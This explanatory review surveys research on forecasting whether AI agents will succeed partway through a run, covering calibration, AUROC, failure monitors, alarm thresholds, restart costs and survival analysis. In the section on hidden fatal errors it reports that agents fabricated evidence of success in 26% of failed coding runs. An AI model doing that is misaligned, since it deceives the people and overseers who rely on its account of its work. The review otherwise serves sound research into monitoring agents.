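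The researchers counted changes of direction by searching the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They checked this method against human labels in 200 runs and found that almost every switch it detected was real, but that it missed about a quarter of the real switches. Even so, it found switches in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 37% and 1.3.

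Confidence became more informative after the last switch. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones, and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones. Because AUROC rose at all three levels, question difficulty can't explain the whole pattern.

But this might be because steps after the last switch are closer to the end of the run, where confidence becomes more informative anyway. Also, nobody watching a run can tell whether the latest switch will be the last.

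Results on coding tasks give the explanation some independent support. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, only half of the runs had switches, and the average was 2.1 per run. Three of the models had halfway AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. Li and colleagues suggest that early steps matter more in coding because commands change files, which constrains later work, while an abandoned web search has no such effect. However, these AUROCs compare runs of different tasks, so part of the early signal may come from recognising hard tasks, an effect that same-task AUROC would exclude.

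Even in coding, a visible mistake is a poor predictor of failure. Shen and colleagues had AI judges look for the first mistake in agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. The newest judges flagged mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs. Either the agents recovered from these mistakes or the judges flagged harmless steps. Either way, an alarm at the first apparent mistake would have interrupted runs that went on to succeed.

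### When late sharpening is honest

A good forecast can become informative only at the end of a run. Suppose that at each step a research agent has a 5% chance of finding the right answer and a 5% chance of settling on a wrong one, and that either event ends the run. Until then, its chance of success is exactly 0.5, however long it has been searching, so the correct forecast is 0.5 in every run. AUROC is therefore 0.5 at the 10%, 50% and 90% marks. If the agent can recognise the right answer when it finds it, AUROC rises to 1 at the end.

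Real runs do contain some earlier evidence. Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1 (2026), read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. The table compares GLM-5.1's AUROC with that of GLM-4.7's own confidence.

| Progress | Agent's confidence | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.622 |
| 50% | 0.560 | 0.680 |
| 90% | 0.701 | 0.767 |
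| 100% | 0.933 | 0.806 |

The agent's confidence therefore did not reflect evidence that was available in the record, perhaps because the prompt asked about the current step. The second model's figure at the halfway point was still far below the agent's figure at completion, which suggests that much of the decisive evidence came late. Restarting runs from their halfway points would show how much of the outcome was still undecided then. The comparison covers only one agent on one benchmark.

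Forecasts may improve more sharply at the end of a task when the forecaster can check the result. A BrowseComp answer has to fit several clues, so an agent that finds the right person or place can often confirm it. On Terminal-Bench, agents can run commands and see the output, and their confidence at completion had AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.87. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers couldn't run the code, and their forecasts for finished patches had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.58.

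On question-answering tasks too, an agent's forecast can still be poor at the end of a run. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) studied agents built on models from 2024 and 2025. Stated confidence at the end of a run had an AUROC of 0.66 on short factual questions, 0.59 on graduate-level science questions and 0.61 on Humanity's Last Exam. The models Li and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.86 on the same exam. The two studies used different models, tools and prompts, any of which could explain the gap.

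### Trying again after a doubtful answer

If an agent's confidence is informative only at the end of a run, it makes sense to act on it then. Li and colleagues compared two existing ways of acting on low confidence. One interrupts the run whenever confidence falls below 80% and has the agent reconsider its plan. The other waits for the answer and, if final confidence is below 90%, restarts the task with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. It allows up to ten attempts.

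Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps with both models tested and on all three research benchmarks. The count included the steps of every abandoned attempt, so the gain didn't come merely from using more compute. But the two methods differ in both what they do and when they do it, so part of the gain might come from a fresh start working better than reconsidering mid-run.

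Halfway through, a threshold of 90% flagged almost every run, including 96% of those that later failed. Only 64% of the flagged runs failed, barely more than the overall failure rate of 62%. At completion, the same threshold flagged 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed.

### Why confidence rises in one study and falls in another

The three studies differ in almost every part of their design.

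| Study | Forecaster | Question | Checkpoints | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | The agent | Will you resolve the issue with your remaining calls? | Every tool call and after submission | Rose for every Sonnet model, fell substantially only for GPT-4o |
| Kaddour and colleagues | A new reviewer using the same model | Will this run succeed? | 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | Fell for all three models |
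| Li and colleagues | The agent | Will this step find relevant information? | Every step, compared by percentage of the run | 77% halfway, 65% at the end |

The direction of the change on research tasks is less clear than it appears in the last row. Li and colleagues also report that final confidence was 15 points above its earlier average in correct runs and 6 points below it in incorrect ones. With 31% of the runs correct, those changes would nearly cancel out. The two results evidently use different averages, and the earlier average covers the first 70% of the run, not its midpoint.

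In the coding studies, the model's developer can't fully explain how forecasts changed, because those of Claude models moved in opposite directions. Whether the forecaster is doing the work or reviewing it may matter more. An agent in the middle of a repair can see its own plan and earlier forecasts, while a new reviewer sees false starts and unfinished code without being committed to them. However, a simple preference for one's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

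The prompts also differed. Barkan and colleagues told the agent that 70 calls were more than the task strictly required, which could encourage optimism. Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for signs of confusion, which could encourage pessimism. Their tasks were also harder, and the agents solved only 22% to 35% of them, so the reviewer had more failures to detect.

Finally, the studies' checkpoints cover different parts of the run. The last review of an unfinished run came at 75%, before the agent had completed its patch. Barkan and colleagues' averages include the moment of submission, when an agent presumably believes it has succeeded. Confidence could therefore fall in the middle of a run and recover at the end, with each study measuring only one of these changes. The high forecasts for finished patches fit this idea, but they came from a different prompt.

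No study changed one of these conditions while keeping the others fixed. In a direct test, researchers would ask the agent and a reviewer the same question about the same runs, at the same fixed steps and again after submission.

### Evidence that failure shows early

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) predicted failure much earlier than these results would suggest is possible, from an agent's first search on HotpotQA. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to visible features such as how many words the question shared with the search results, and did not use stated confidence. The classifier's AUROC on held-out runs was 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models from 2024.

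But the researchers caused many of the failures themselves by giving some runs search results about the wrong topic and others plausible but wrong pages. The remaining runs received proper results. Qwen2.5-7B's answers were exactly correct in 33.7% of runs with proper results, 6.7% with plausible wrong pages and 2.0% with off-topic results. If the three kinds of run were equally common, a forecaster given only the kind of run would have an AUROC of about 0.79. Nearly all of the classifier's success could therefore come from detecting bad search results.

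Detecting a broken tool is useful, but it predicts failure only if the tool stays broken. In another condition, the agent received one misleading result, then accurate ones. The classifier's AUROC fell to 0.516 on those runs because the later evidence often corrected the error. Path switching poses the same problem, since a bad start is weak evidence of failure when the agent can still recover.

Other early signals come from models trained on finished runs. *Doomed from the Start* reports that probes of an agent's internal activations predict failure from the first round of interaction. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains an outside predictor on partial runs and lets it stop a run when it is at least 90% sure of success or failure. It reached that confidence before the end in 45% of runs on τ²-bench and 37% on BFCLv3, a test of tool use. Its predictions were right 90% of the time on BFCLv3 but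 84% on τ²-bench, where it was somewhat overconfident.

Small models may have little ability to tell early in a run whether they will succeed, unless they are trained to. In recordings from three environments, Hathidara found that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence predicted success with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58. With all steps pooled, step number and output length alone had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86. Once Hathidara adjusted for both factors, the model's confidence was close to chance in all three environments.

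### Newer models

The three main studies don't include the leading models of late 2026, and evidence about those models comes mostly from studies of related questions. *BAGEN* (2026) had five frontier agents estimate their remaining budget at each step and warn the user if they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks they were unlikely to complete. Stronger agents were only slightly better at judging their budgets (a correlation of about 0.35).

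*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked models released during 2026 to forecast how long a task would take them. In the main experiments, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mostly overestimated how long they would take. In an earlier trial on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing programs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to guess about an hour and a half, whatever the task. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its guesses were nearly right overall, but only by accident. GPT-5.5 made similar guesses and took only 17.5 minutes on average.

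More information didn't reliably help newer models either. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the task description, then added documentation, then let them explore with tools before forecasting. Neither model's error fell consistently, and Sol's forecasts only grew longer. A forecaster that relies on how long such tasks usually take, or how often they succeed, would also fail to improve reliably as it got more information during a run.

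## Measuring how early a warning comes and what it costs

The simplest way to turn forecasts into an alarm is to set a threshold c, such as 0.1, and raise the alarm at the first step where F_t is at or below c. A supervisor then stops the run, restarts it or steps in. This rule is scored by run rather than by forecast, so an alarm on a run that would have succeeded is a false alarm even if only one step in a hundred triggers it. Lowering c gives fewer false alarms, but the remaining alarms come later.

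### Lead time

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to set a due date in January 2030. The agent clicked "Previous Month" in the calendar at steps 8 and 9. It later closed the calendar, cycled among the same three page elements for 14 steps, restarted the form and reached its 30-step limit. The monitor's risk estimate crossed the alarm threshold at step 8.

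The lead time was 22 steps, measured to the end of the run. This measure is easy to compute because every run has an end, and it shows how much work stopping at the alarm could save. But it makes monitors look better when agents fail slowly. With a limit of 60 steps, the same alarm could have had a lead time of 52.

The alarm came with no delay when measured from the decisive error. Pan and colleagues look for the first critical error that the agent never corrects and that is linked to the final failure. A language model picks this step after reading the whole failed run. On 150 runs that people had also labelled, 80% of its choices fell within one step of theirs. The delay after this error shows how quickly a monitor detects trouble. It doesn't show that the run was lost at step 8, since the agent could still have opened the year menu at step 10.

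A supervisor who wants to rescue runs needs to know the last moment when help would still work. Suppose the run ends at step 30 and filling in the form correctly takes ten steps. Help then works until step 20, so the alarm at step 8 leaves 12 steps to spare, while an alarm at step 25 is useless even though it comes five steps before the end. The last useful moment is the hardest reference point to establish because it depends on the kind of help. An evaluator would have to restart failing runs with help from later and later steps and find where the success rate drops sharply. Some help works badly whenever it comes. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) puts the gain from perfect failure prediction at no more than 4 to 8 percentage points, because correcting an agent mid-run also does harm.

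Failures without an alarm have no lead time, and leaving them out of the average favors a monitor that flags only the obvious cases. Suppose ten runs fail. Monitor A flags two of them 40 steps before the end, and monitor B flags eight of them 20 steps before the end. The average lead time over flagged failures is 40 steps for A and 20 for B. If missed failures count as zero, the averages are 8 for A and 16 for B. Another useful measure is the share of failures flagged early enough to act, say ten steps before the end.

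Scoring also requires a rule for alarms that come before the decisive error. Pan and colleagues count them as misses, which makes sense if the monitor's job is to spot errors. But a forecaster of eventual success may rightly give a low probability at step 3 of a very hard task, and this rule would deny it credit for being early.

### Repeated looks add false alarms

Suppose a monitor looks at a run 20 times, and each look has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm on a run that will succeed. If the looks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

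1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33.

Keeping the total to 5% would require a rate of 0.26% per look.

In practice, checks are not independent, because a run that seems troubled at step 10 often still seems troubled at step 11. *Doomed from the Start* gives the example of two checks that each let 98% of successful runs through. If both stop the same runs, 98% survive, but if they stop different ones, only 96% do. Twenty checks that each stop 2% of successful runs could together stop anywhere from 2% to 40% of them, so the false-alarm rate per check is a poor guide to the rate per run.

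Calibrating on whole runs solves this problem. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to give a failure score to a coding agent's latest three actions and their results every three steps, starting at step 5. They took the highest score from each successful run in a calibration set, then chose a threshold that would stop at most 5% of those runs.

The threshold did not carry over well to new tasks. It stopped 1.0% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs on SWE-bench Verified but 27.8% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, although the monitor ranked failures about equally well on both. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs, which get more checks, may be part of the reason. But the median successful run had 13 steps and three checks on Verified, and 16 steps and four checks on Pro. One extra check can hardly explain an increase this large, so the monitor probably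 also gave successful runs on Pro higher failure scores.

### What calibration buys

If the forecasts equal q_t, the number of looks stops mattering. Suppose every run starts at 0.6 and the alarm goes off at 0.1 or below. Let a be the share of runs that ever get an alarm. At the moment of the alarm, a run's chance of success is at most 0.1. A run that never gets one has a chance of at most 1. Because q_t has no predictable drift, the average over both groups must still equal the starting value:

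0.6 ≤ 0.1a + 1 × (1 − a), so a ≤ 0.4/0.9 = 0.444.

At most a tenth of the flagged runs go on to succeed, so flagged successes make up at most 0.0444 of all runs. Successes as a whole make up 0.6, and

0.0444/0.6 = 0.074.

At most 7.4% of successful runs ever get an alarm, whether the forecaster looks five times or five thousand. For an opening forecast F_1 and a threshold c, the same steps give a limit of

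c/(1 − c) × (1 − F_1)/F_1.

With c = 0.1, the limit is 1.2% for tasks whose forecast starts at 0.9 and 26% for tasks whose forecast starts at 0.3. Using a single threshold for all tasks can therefore lose a far larger share of the successes on hard tasks than on easy ones.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a ratio that gives the same limit. The ratio is the current odds of failure, (1 − q_t)/q_t, divided by the odds at the start. It begins at 1, and among runs that will succeed it is a martingale, so its expected value stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k. A forecast of 0.1 means failure odds of 9, and the starting odds were 0.4/0.6, so the ratio is 9 × 1.5 = 13.5. The chance that a run that will succeed ever reaches that ratio is therefore at most 1/13.5, which is again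 7.4%.

If an honest forecaster starts at 0.5, an alarm at 0.25 will flag at most a third of the successful runs. Calibration at each step separately does not guarantee this limit. The forgetful reviewer from the discussion of movement remembers only the latest of ten checks and forecasts 0.75 after a pass and 0.25 after a failure. Its forecasts are calibrated at every step, but the same alarm flags 1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 94% of the successful runs.

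Sadhuka and colleagues had the same problem with real scores. On HotpotQA, Claude Haiku 3.5 stated a probability of success after every tool call, and the simplest rule raised an alarm when that probability fell below the target, which was the highest false-alarm rate they would accept. With a target of 40%, the rule flagged 60% of the successful runs. Recalibrating the scores didn't keep false alarms within the target either. Even perfect forecasts would not guarantee that under this rule, because the limit on the false-alarm rate depends on the opening forecast as well as the threshold.

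Their own method fits a classifier at each step to all the scores so far and converts its output to the failure-odds ratio. It then sets the threshold from the highest ratio that each successful calibration run reached. At the same 40% false-alarm target, it flagged 31% of successes and 78% of failures. Setting a threshold on the raw scores in this way also met the target, flagging 12% of successes, but caught only 36% of failures. With their settings, the guarantee requires at least 49 successful calibration runs for a 10% target and at least 116 for a 5% target.

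### Accuracy against earliness

Each threshold strikes a different balance between accuracy and earliness, so evaluators often plot the results for all of them. For each threshold, they treat an alarm as a prediction of failure and silence as a prediction of success. One axis shows how often these predictions are right, and the other shows how far into the run the alarms came. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines earliness as the alarm's position as a fraction of the run, averaged over the runs that had an alarm, so lower values are better.

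The area that a curve encloses, called the hypervolume, summarizes the set of thresholds in one number. Suppose one threshold gives an accuracy of 0.70 with alarms 30% of the way through, and another gives 0.80 with alarms at 60%. Measured from the worst corner, where accuracy is 0 and alarms come at the very end, the early threshold covers a rectangle of 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49. The late one adds a strip of 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, for a total of 0.53. But if half of the runs fail, a monitor that flags every run at the first turn has an accuracy of 0.5 and an area of almost 0.5, so the area means little without the failure rate. Earliness also leaves out missed failures, so a plot of the share of failures caught should accompany the curve. Baidya and colleagues include one.

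How early an alarm can come depends on when evidence of failure appears. Baidya and colleagues had three language models read complete failed runs and rate each turn's relevance to the failure from 1 to 5. Only 5% to 11% of the turns averaged 4 or more.

| Benchmark | Task | Position of the first highly relevant turn |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion for Good | Persuading someone to donate | 59.0% |
| AppWorld | Using apps through code | 62.8% |
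| ALFWorld | Simulated household | 68.6% |
| PCS | Customer support | 72.9% |
| BETOLD | Booking appointments | 83.6% |

The pattern is consistent with the weak midway signals in agents' own forecasts. But it doesn't limit how early a forecaster could predict failure, because the judges knew how each run ended and were looking for turns that explained the failure. A faint early sign, such as an unusually vague plan, might help a forecaster without looking like a cause in hindsight. Human ratings of 50 runs showed the same pattern and correlated moderately to strongly with the models' ratings.

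Baidya and colleagues' monitor combines an ordinary forecast from the prefix with a second signal, trained only on outcomes, of which turns tend to matter. A learned rule then decides when to raise the alarm. On the two agent benchmarks, a plain threshold on the combined forecast achieved most of the performance. The learned rule raised the area from 0.712 to 0.744 on AppWorld and from 0.887 to 0.896 on ALFWorld. The monitor had a clearer advantage in price. Asking GPT-5.2 for a forecast at each turn cost about $0.03 and took more than three seconds on these benchmarks, while the small monitor cost less than $0.00003 and took about a tenth of a second at most.

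### Spreading the risk over early checks

If a monitor is allowed to stop 10% of the runs that would have succeeded, its designer can decide how to divide those losses between early and late checks. Stopping a run earlier saves more work, but the decision is based on less evidence. The system in *Doomed from the Start* probes the agent's internal activations at each of the first six rounds, with a separate limit for each round on how many successful runs it may stop. The researchers tried all 46,656 combinations of the six limits on one set of tasks. To meet an overall target of keeping 90% of successful runs, they considered only combinations that kept at least 92% through all six checks, which left a margin for error, and chose the one that saved the most tokens. They then measured the result on other tasks.

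On TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, the chosen combination of checks saved 60.2% of the tokens generated by Qwen-2.5-7B. The best single check saved 40.1%, and six equally strict checks saved 8.3%. On WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, the combination saved 54.9%, the best single check saved 8.3%, and equally strict checks saved nothing. The probe's AUROC on WebShop rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third, so a strict check at round 1 would have stopped good runs for little gain. With a target of 95%, the combination still saved 45.0% on TextCraft and 41.5% on WebShop.

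Many successful test runs are needed to show that a monitor rarely stops runs that would have succeeded. Even if it stops none of n such runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it keeps at least a share of 0.05^(1/n) of successes. Showing that it keeps at least 98% takes 149 successful runs, and showing 99% takes 299.

These agents were small, and the published AUROCs compare runs of different tasks. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed two newer coding models, the average same-task AUROC was only about 0.51. Some of the savings on TextCraft and WebShop may therefore come from recognising hard tasks, which a supervisor could also do by looking at the task before the first round.

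### Savings and lost successes in software repair

Liang and colleagues replayed complete runs to work out which ones their monitor would have stopped. The table gives the results for the main version of the monitor. Both cost columns include monitoring and compare the total with the cost of letting every run finish.

| Agent and benchmark | Successes stopped | Failures stopped | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
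|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Verified | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | −5% | −4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Verified | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% | +0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Pro | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | −45% | −24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pro | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | −36% | −30.6% |

In the third row the monitor stopped more good runs than bad ones, yet the cost per solved task fell by a quarter. The measure allows this because of what it assumes about the value of a success. Let g be the share of running costs that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of running costs, and r the share of successes lost. The cost per solved task changes by a factor of

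(1 − g + m)/(1 − r),

which is below 1 whenever g is greater than m + r. Losing 1% of the successes then counts the same as spending 1% more, so the measure values each solved task at exactly what it costs on average to solve one.

For GPT-5.6 Luna on Verified, that is 9 cents. The 425 runs cost $28.44, and the monitor saved about $1.55 after its own costs but lost three solved tasks, a saving of about 52 cents per lost solution. Anyone who values a repaired bug at more than that would have done better to let the runs finish. Cost per solved task is the right measure for someone who has an endless supply of similar tasks and can spend the savings on the next one, but not for someone who needs these particular bugs fixed.

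A better forecaster can still lose money if its own calls cost more than its alarms save. Claude Opus 5, which read the same excerpts from Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on Verified as the small monitor, had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.747 against the small monitor's 0.561. Its alarms avoided 16.0% of the running costs and lost 4.3% of the successes, but its calls cost 44.9% as much as the runs. By the formula, the cost per solved task was multiplied by (1 − 0.160 + 0.449)/(1 − 0.043) = 1.35, an increase of 35%.

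*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used an even smaller monitor, with 0.6 billion parameters, on runs of up to 100 steps. During training, the monitor learned from the final outcome and from how many of the failing tests the agent's edits had fixed so far. It raised no alarms in the first 20 steps. With a target of 5% false alarms, it saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens across four agents. For Qwen3.6-27B, it caught 30.5% of failures and saved 20.4% of tokens, while a rule that only counted steps caught 19.8% and saved 11.4%. For the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, both caught 34.7% of failures, but the monitor saved 15.7% of tokens and the step counter saved 10.9%, because the step counter's alarms came later.

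Detection rates on web tasks were broadly similar. Pan and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to signs such as repeated clicks, error messages and disagreement among ten samples of the agent's next move. When they allowed false alarms on 5% of successful runs, their best versions caught 24.2% of failures on WebArena-Lite and 22.6% on Online-Mind2Web. At 20% false alarms, they caught about 44% on both. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Pan and colleagues chose each threshold on the same runs they scored.

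### Restarting after an alarm

Stopping runs without restarting them can only reduce the number of solved tasks. Wang and colleagues also restarted the runs that their monitor stopped, using a looser target of 25% false alarms. For Qwen3.6-27B, which solved 66.6% of tasks on its own, their percentages work out to 388 flagged runs per 1,000, of which 228 would have failed and 160 would have succeeded. Restarting solves 46 of the 228 but fails on 44 of the 160, so the net gain is two solved tasks, while token use rises by 18%.

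The result improved when the new attempt could inspect the old attempt's code changes and choose whether to apply them. This version rescued 66 runs and lost only 14, raising the success rate to 71.8%, but it used 44% more tokens than single runs without a monitor. Part of the increase came from letting the flagged run continue until its edits had settled, because stopping it in the middle of a repair left the new attempt with broken code.

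Fresh starts succeeded in about 72% of the runs that would have succeeded without one, but in only 20% of those that would have failed. Evidently, much of what makes a run fail, and so much of what the monitor was detecting, comes from the task and is still there on the next attempt.

### Stop, continue or restart

In the earlier example, finishing a run costs the supervisor $10 and a success is worth $40, so the threshold for continuing is a forecast of 0.25. At a forecast of 0.3, continuing gains the supervisor $2 on average, regardless of what the run has already cost.

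A restart changes the comparison. If a fresh attempt costs $16 and succeeds half the time, it is worth 0.5 × $40 − $16 = $4. With time for only one more attempt, the supervisor should now stop and restart, and would have to see a forecast above 0.35 to continue. But if tests at the end will show whether the run has failed, the supervisor can finish it first and restart only after a failure. That is worth

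0.3 × $40 − $10 + 0.7 × $4 = $4.80,

slightly more than restarting at once. The break-even forecast is then 10/36, or about 0.28.

A forecast error can cost more than the difference in value between these options. If the true probability is 0.1, finishing first is worth −$2.40, which is $6.40 less than restarting immediately.

This assumes that a fresh attempt has an even chance of success. If the forecast is low because the task is hard, a fresh attempt may also have a chance of only 0.3, which makes it worth 0.3 × $40 − $16 = −$4. The supervisor should then let the current run finish, since that costs only $10 for the same chance of success. A forecast of 0.3 can therefore justify a restart on one task but not on another, depending on whether the current attempt is going worse than attempts at that task usually do.

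### What monitoring adds under a fixed budget

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how well a monitor must judge individual attempts for stopping them to be worthwhile. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each turn, a policy picks an unsolved task, draws one of its recorded attempts at random and receives the outcome. All the tokens in that attempt count against the budget, unless the policy stops it early, in which case only the tokens up to that point count. The score is the number of different tasks solved before the budget runs out.

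With a budget of two million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn, 162 when a policy chose tasks using difficulty estimates from another model's results, and 173 when the policy knew every task's true success rate. All the policies that accounted for token use also knew how many tokens the model used on average for each task, which a new user would not know.

Stopping attempts made almost no difference. With a second model, Laguna-XS.2, the researchers added a monitor that judged each attempt after five turns and stopped those it judged bad. Across the budgets they tried, the monitor changed the average number of solved tasks by between −4.2 and −0.6, and every interval included zero. When they used the monitor without choosing tasks, they solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than by choosing tasks, and no more than by taking tasks in turn.

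They then simulated monitors of any desired accuracy. With a budget of ten million tokens, stopping attempts after five turns began to help when the monitor's same-task AUROC reached about 0.84. With five million tokens, the threshold was about 0.93. If the monitor's mistakes fell mostly on hard tasks, it needed an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00. The early monitors they measured had AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.55. In a separate collection of runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens, probably because a small budget goes mostly to easy tasks, where there are few failures to cut short.

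The replay is consistent with the savings Wang and colleagues measured. Their monitor waits 20 steps, by which point there is stronger evidence about the individual attempt, and they compared it with letting every run finish, not with using the tokens on other tasks. The figures of 0.84 and 0.93 don't apply to someone with only one task to complete, who has no other task to use the tokens on.

In *Divergent Paths*, classifiers given about 33 labelled attempts at a task reached same-task AUROCs in the required range, up to 0.95 on further attempts. But those classifiers read complete runs, when stopping can no longer save anything, and few users have 33 finished attempts at the task they want done. Agent training does produce many attempts at the same task, and an early-stopping version of the method cut computation there by up to 47.3%.

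## Survival analysis: forecasting when a run will succeed or fail

A supervisor may want to know when a run will end as well as whether it will succeed or fail. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown, can be used to forecast both. It also explains why an honest forecast of success can fall during a run even when nothing has gone wrong.

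### Two ways for a run to end

The survival curve gives the probability that a run is still going after t steps. The hazard is the chance that the run ends at the next step, given that it hasn't ended yet. With a hazard of 10% at every step, about 35% of runs (0.9^10) are still going after 10 steps and about 4% (0.9^30) after 30.

Success and failure have separate hazards. If 200 runs reach step 8, and 12 of them succeed there while 8 fail, the two hazards at step 8 are 6% and 4%. A run that hit a limit at step 5 isn't among the 200, so we don't need to know how it would have ended, provided the limit was unrelated to its prospects.

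Suppose the hazards are 6% and 4% at every step. To succeed exactly j steps from now, a run must get through j − 1 steps without ending, which has probability 0.9^(j−1), and then succeed, which has probability 0.06. With d steps left, the chance of success is the sum over all of them:

q = 0.06 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(d−1)) = 0.6 × (1 − 0.9^d).

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) gives the general formula for a constant success hazard μ and failure hazard ε. With d steps left, the probability of success is μ/(μ + ε) × (1 − (1 − μ − ε)^d). In the example, the forecast is 0.6 without a step limit, 0.575 with 30 steps left and 0.39 with 10 left.

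A run that spends 20 of its last 30 steps without succeeding or failing therefore drops from 0.575 to 0.39, and its forecaster has made no mistake. The martingale property still holds. With 30 steps left, the next step brings success with probability 0.06, failure with probability 0.04, and otherwise a forecast of 0.572, so the average is

0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.572 = 0.575.

Forecasts jump to 1 in the runs that succeed and drop to 0 in the runs that fail. The drops offset most of the jumps, and small falls in the runs that continue offset the rest. An evaluator who averages forecasts only over unfinished runs will see a steady decline and may wrongly blame the forecaster.

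The forecast can also rise when the agent shows no sign of progress. If the failure hazard is 14% for the first five steps and 4% afterwards, with no step limit, the correct forecast starts at 0.40 and reaches 0.60 for any run still going after step 5.

A common mistake is to estimate the chance of success from the success hazard alone, which treats failed runs as if they had been cut off and could still succeed. Over 30 steps, this gives 1 − 0.94^30 = 0.84 instead of the correct 0.575.

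Real hazards depend on what the agent is doing. Tran-Truong and Le sort steps into states such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and estimate how often each state leads to every other state, to success and to failure. They can then calculate the success rate under any step limit without running the benchmark again. They tested the method on simulated runs modelled on seven agent designs. After they fitted it to half of the runs, its predicted success curve stayed within 0.053 of the observed curve for the other half. Because the runs were simulated, the test shows that the method can recover a known process but doesn't show that real agents follow such a process.

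In another simulation, the next state depended on the last two states, not just the last one. A check of finishing times missed the difference in all 15 sets of runs, while a direct comparison of the two models detected it every time. A model can therefore predict finishing times correctly and still give the wrong forecast for a run in a particular state.

### Fatal errors that stay hidden

Hazards are easy to estimate when the time of the event is known, as it is for a patient's death. When a run fails, often the only known time is when the agent stopped working.

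*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench. A language model drafted labels for each run, and two people checked and finalized them. The median run lasted 27 steps. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, were past the point of no return by about step 12, and showed an outward sign of failure by about step 16. In one run, the command to move into a code repository failed silently at step 2, so the agent built an entire website in the wrong folder and didn't learn of the mistake until step 23.

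Here, "past the point of no return" means that the annotators saw no later recovery in that run. Some restarts from the same point might have succeeded, so q_t was not necessarily zero.

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after that point. The rest continued, often with the agent fixing the wrong problem, and in 26% of failed runs the agent fabricated evidence of success. A failure hazard based on when runs ended therefore dates many failures far too late.

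Hidden errors also change what an honest forecaster should say. Suppose again that a sound run has a 6% chance of success and a 4% chance of a fatal error at each step, with no limit, but that a run with a fatal error looks normal and carries on. After 10 steps, 39% of runs have succeeded, 35% are still sound and 26% are doomed. The forecaster can't tell the last two groups apart, so the honest forecast for a run still going is

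(0.35 × 0.6 + 0.26 × 0)/(0.35 + 0.26) = 0.34.

After 20 steps the forecast is 0.15, because the passage of time is evidence of failure when failures are not visible. If the errors had been visible, the forecast for the sound runs would have stayed at 0.6.

A careful reader could find traces of some of these errors. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge from the opening parts of runs whether each run was already lost. Of the runs it flagged as lost, 82% were. But it flagged only 18.2% of the lost runs when given just the name of the task, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements.

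### Forecasting afresh at chosen steps

A survival model fitted at the start of a run can't use what happens later. Landmarking, a method from medical statistics, makes a new forecast at each of several chosen steps, called landmarks. At step 20, for example, the forecaster uses the records up to that point from runs still in progress to predict which will succeed within a set window, such as the next 20 steps. Excluding finished runs is not a problem here, because anyone watching at step 20 can tell which runs have finished.

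*Landmark Proportional Subdistribution Hazards Models for Dynamic Prediction of Cumulative Incidence Functions*, a 2019 paper on landmarking with several kinds of event, adapts three measures to this setting. The first, the time-dependent Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened within the window. For an agent, a run that fails within the window and a run that is still working when the window closes both count as 0. The second is the number of events that occurred divided by the number the forecasts implied. If forecasts at step 20 add up to 50 successes and 40 occur, the ratio is 0.8. The third is AUROC among the cases still going at the landmark.

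Brier losses from different landmarks aren't directly comparable. The table shows the honest forecaster from the first example, who knows the two hazards but nothing about the individual runs.

| Steps left | Honest forecast | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.575 | 0.244 |
| 10 | 0.391 | 0.238 |
| 5 | 0.246 | 0.185 |
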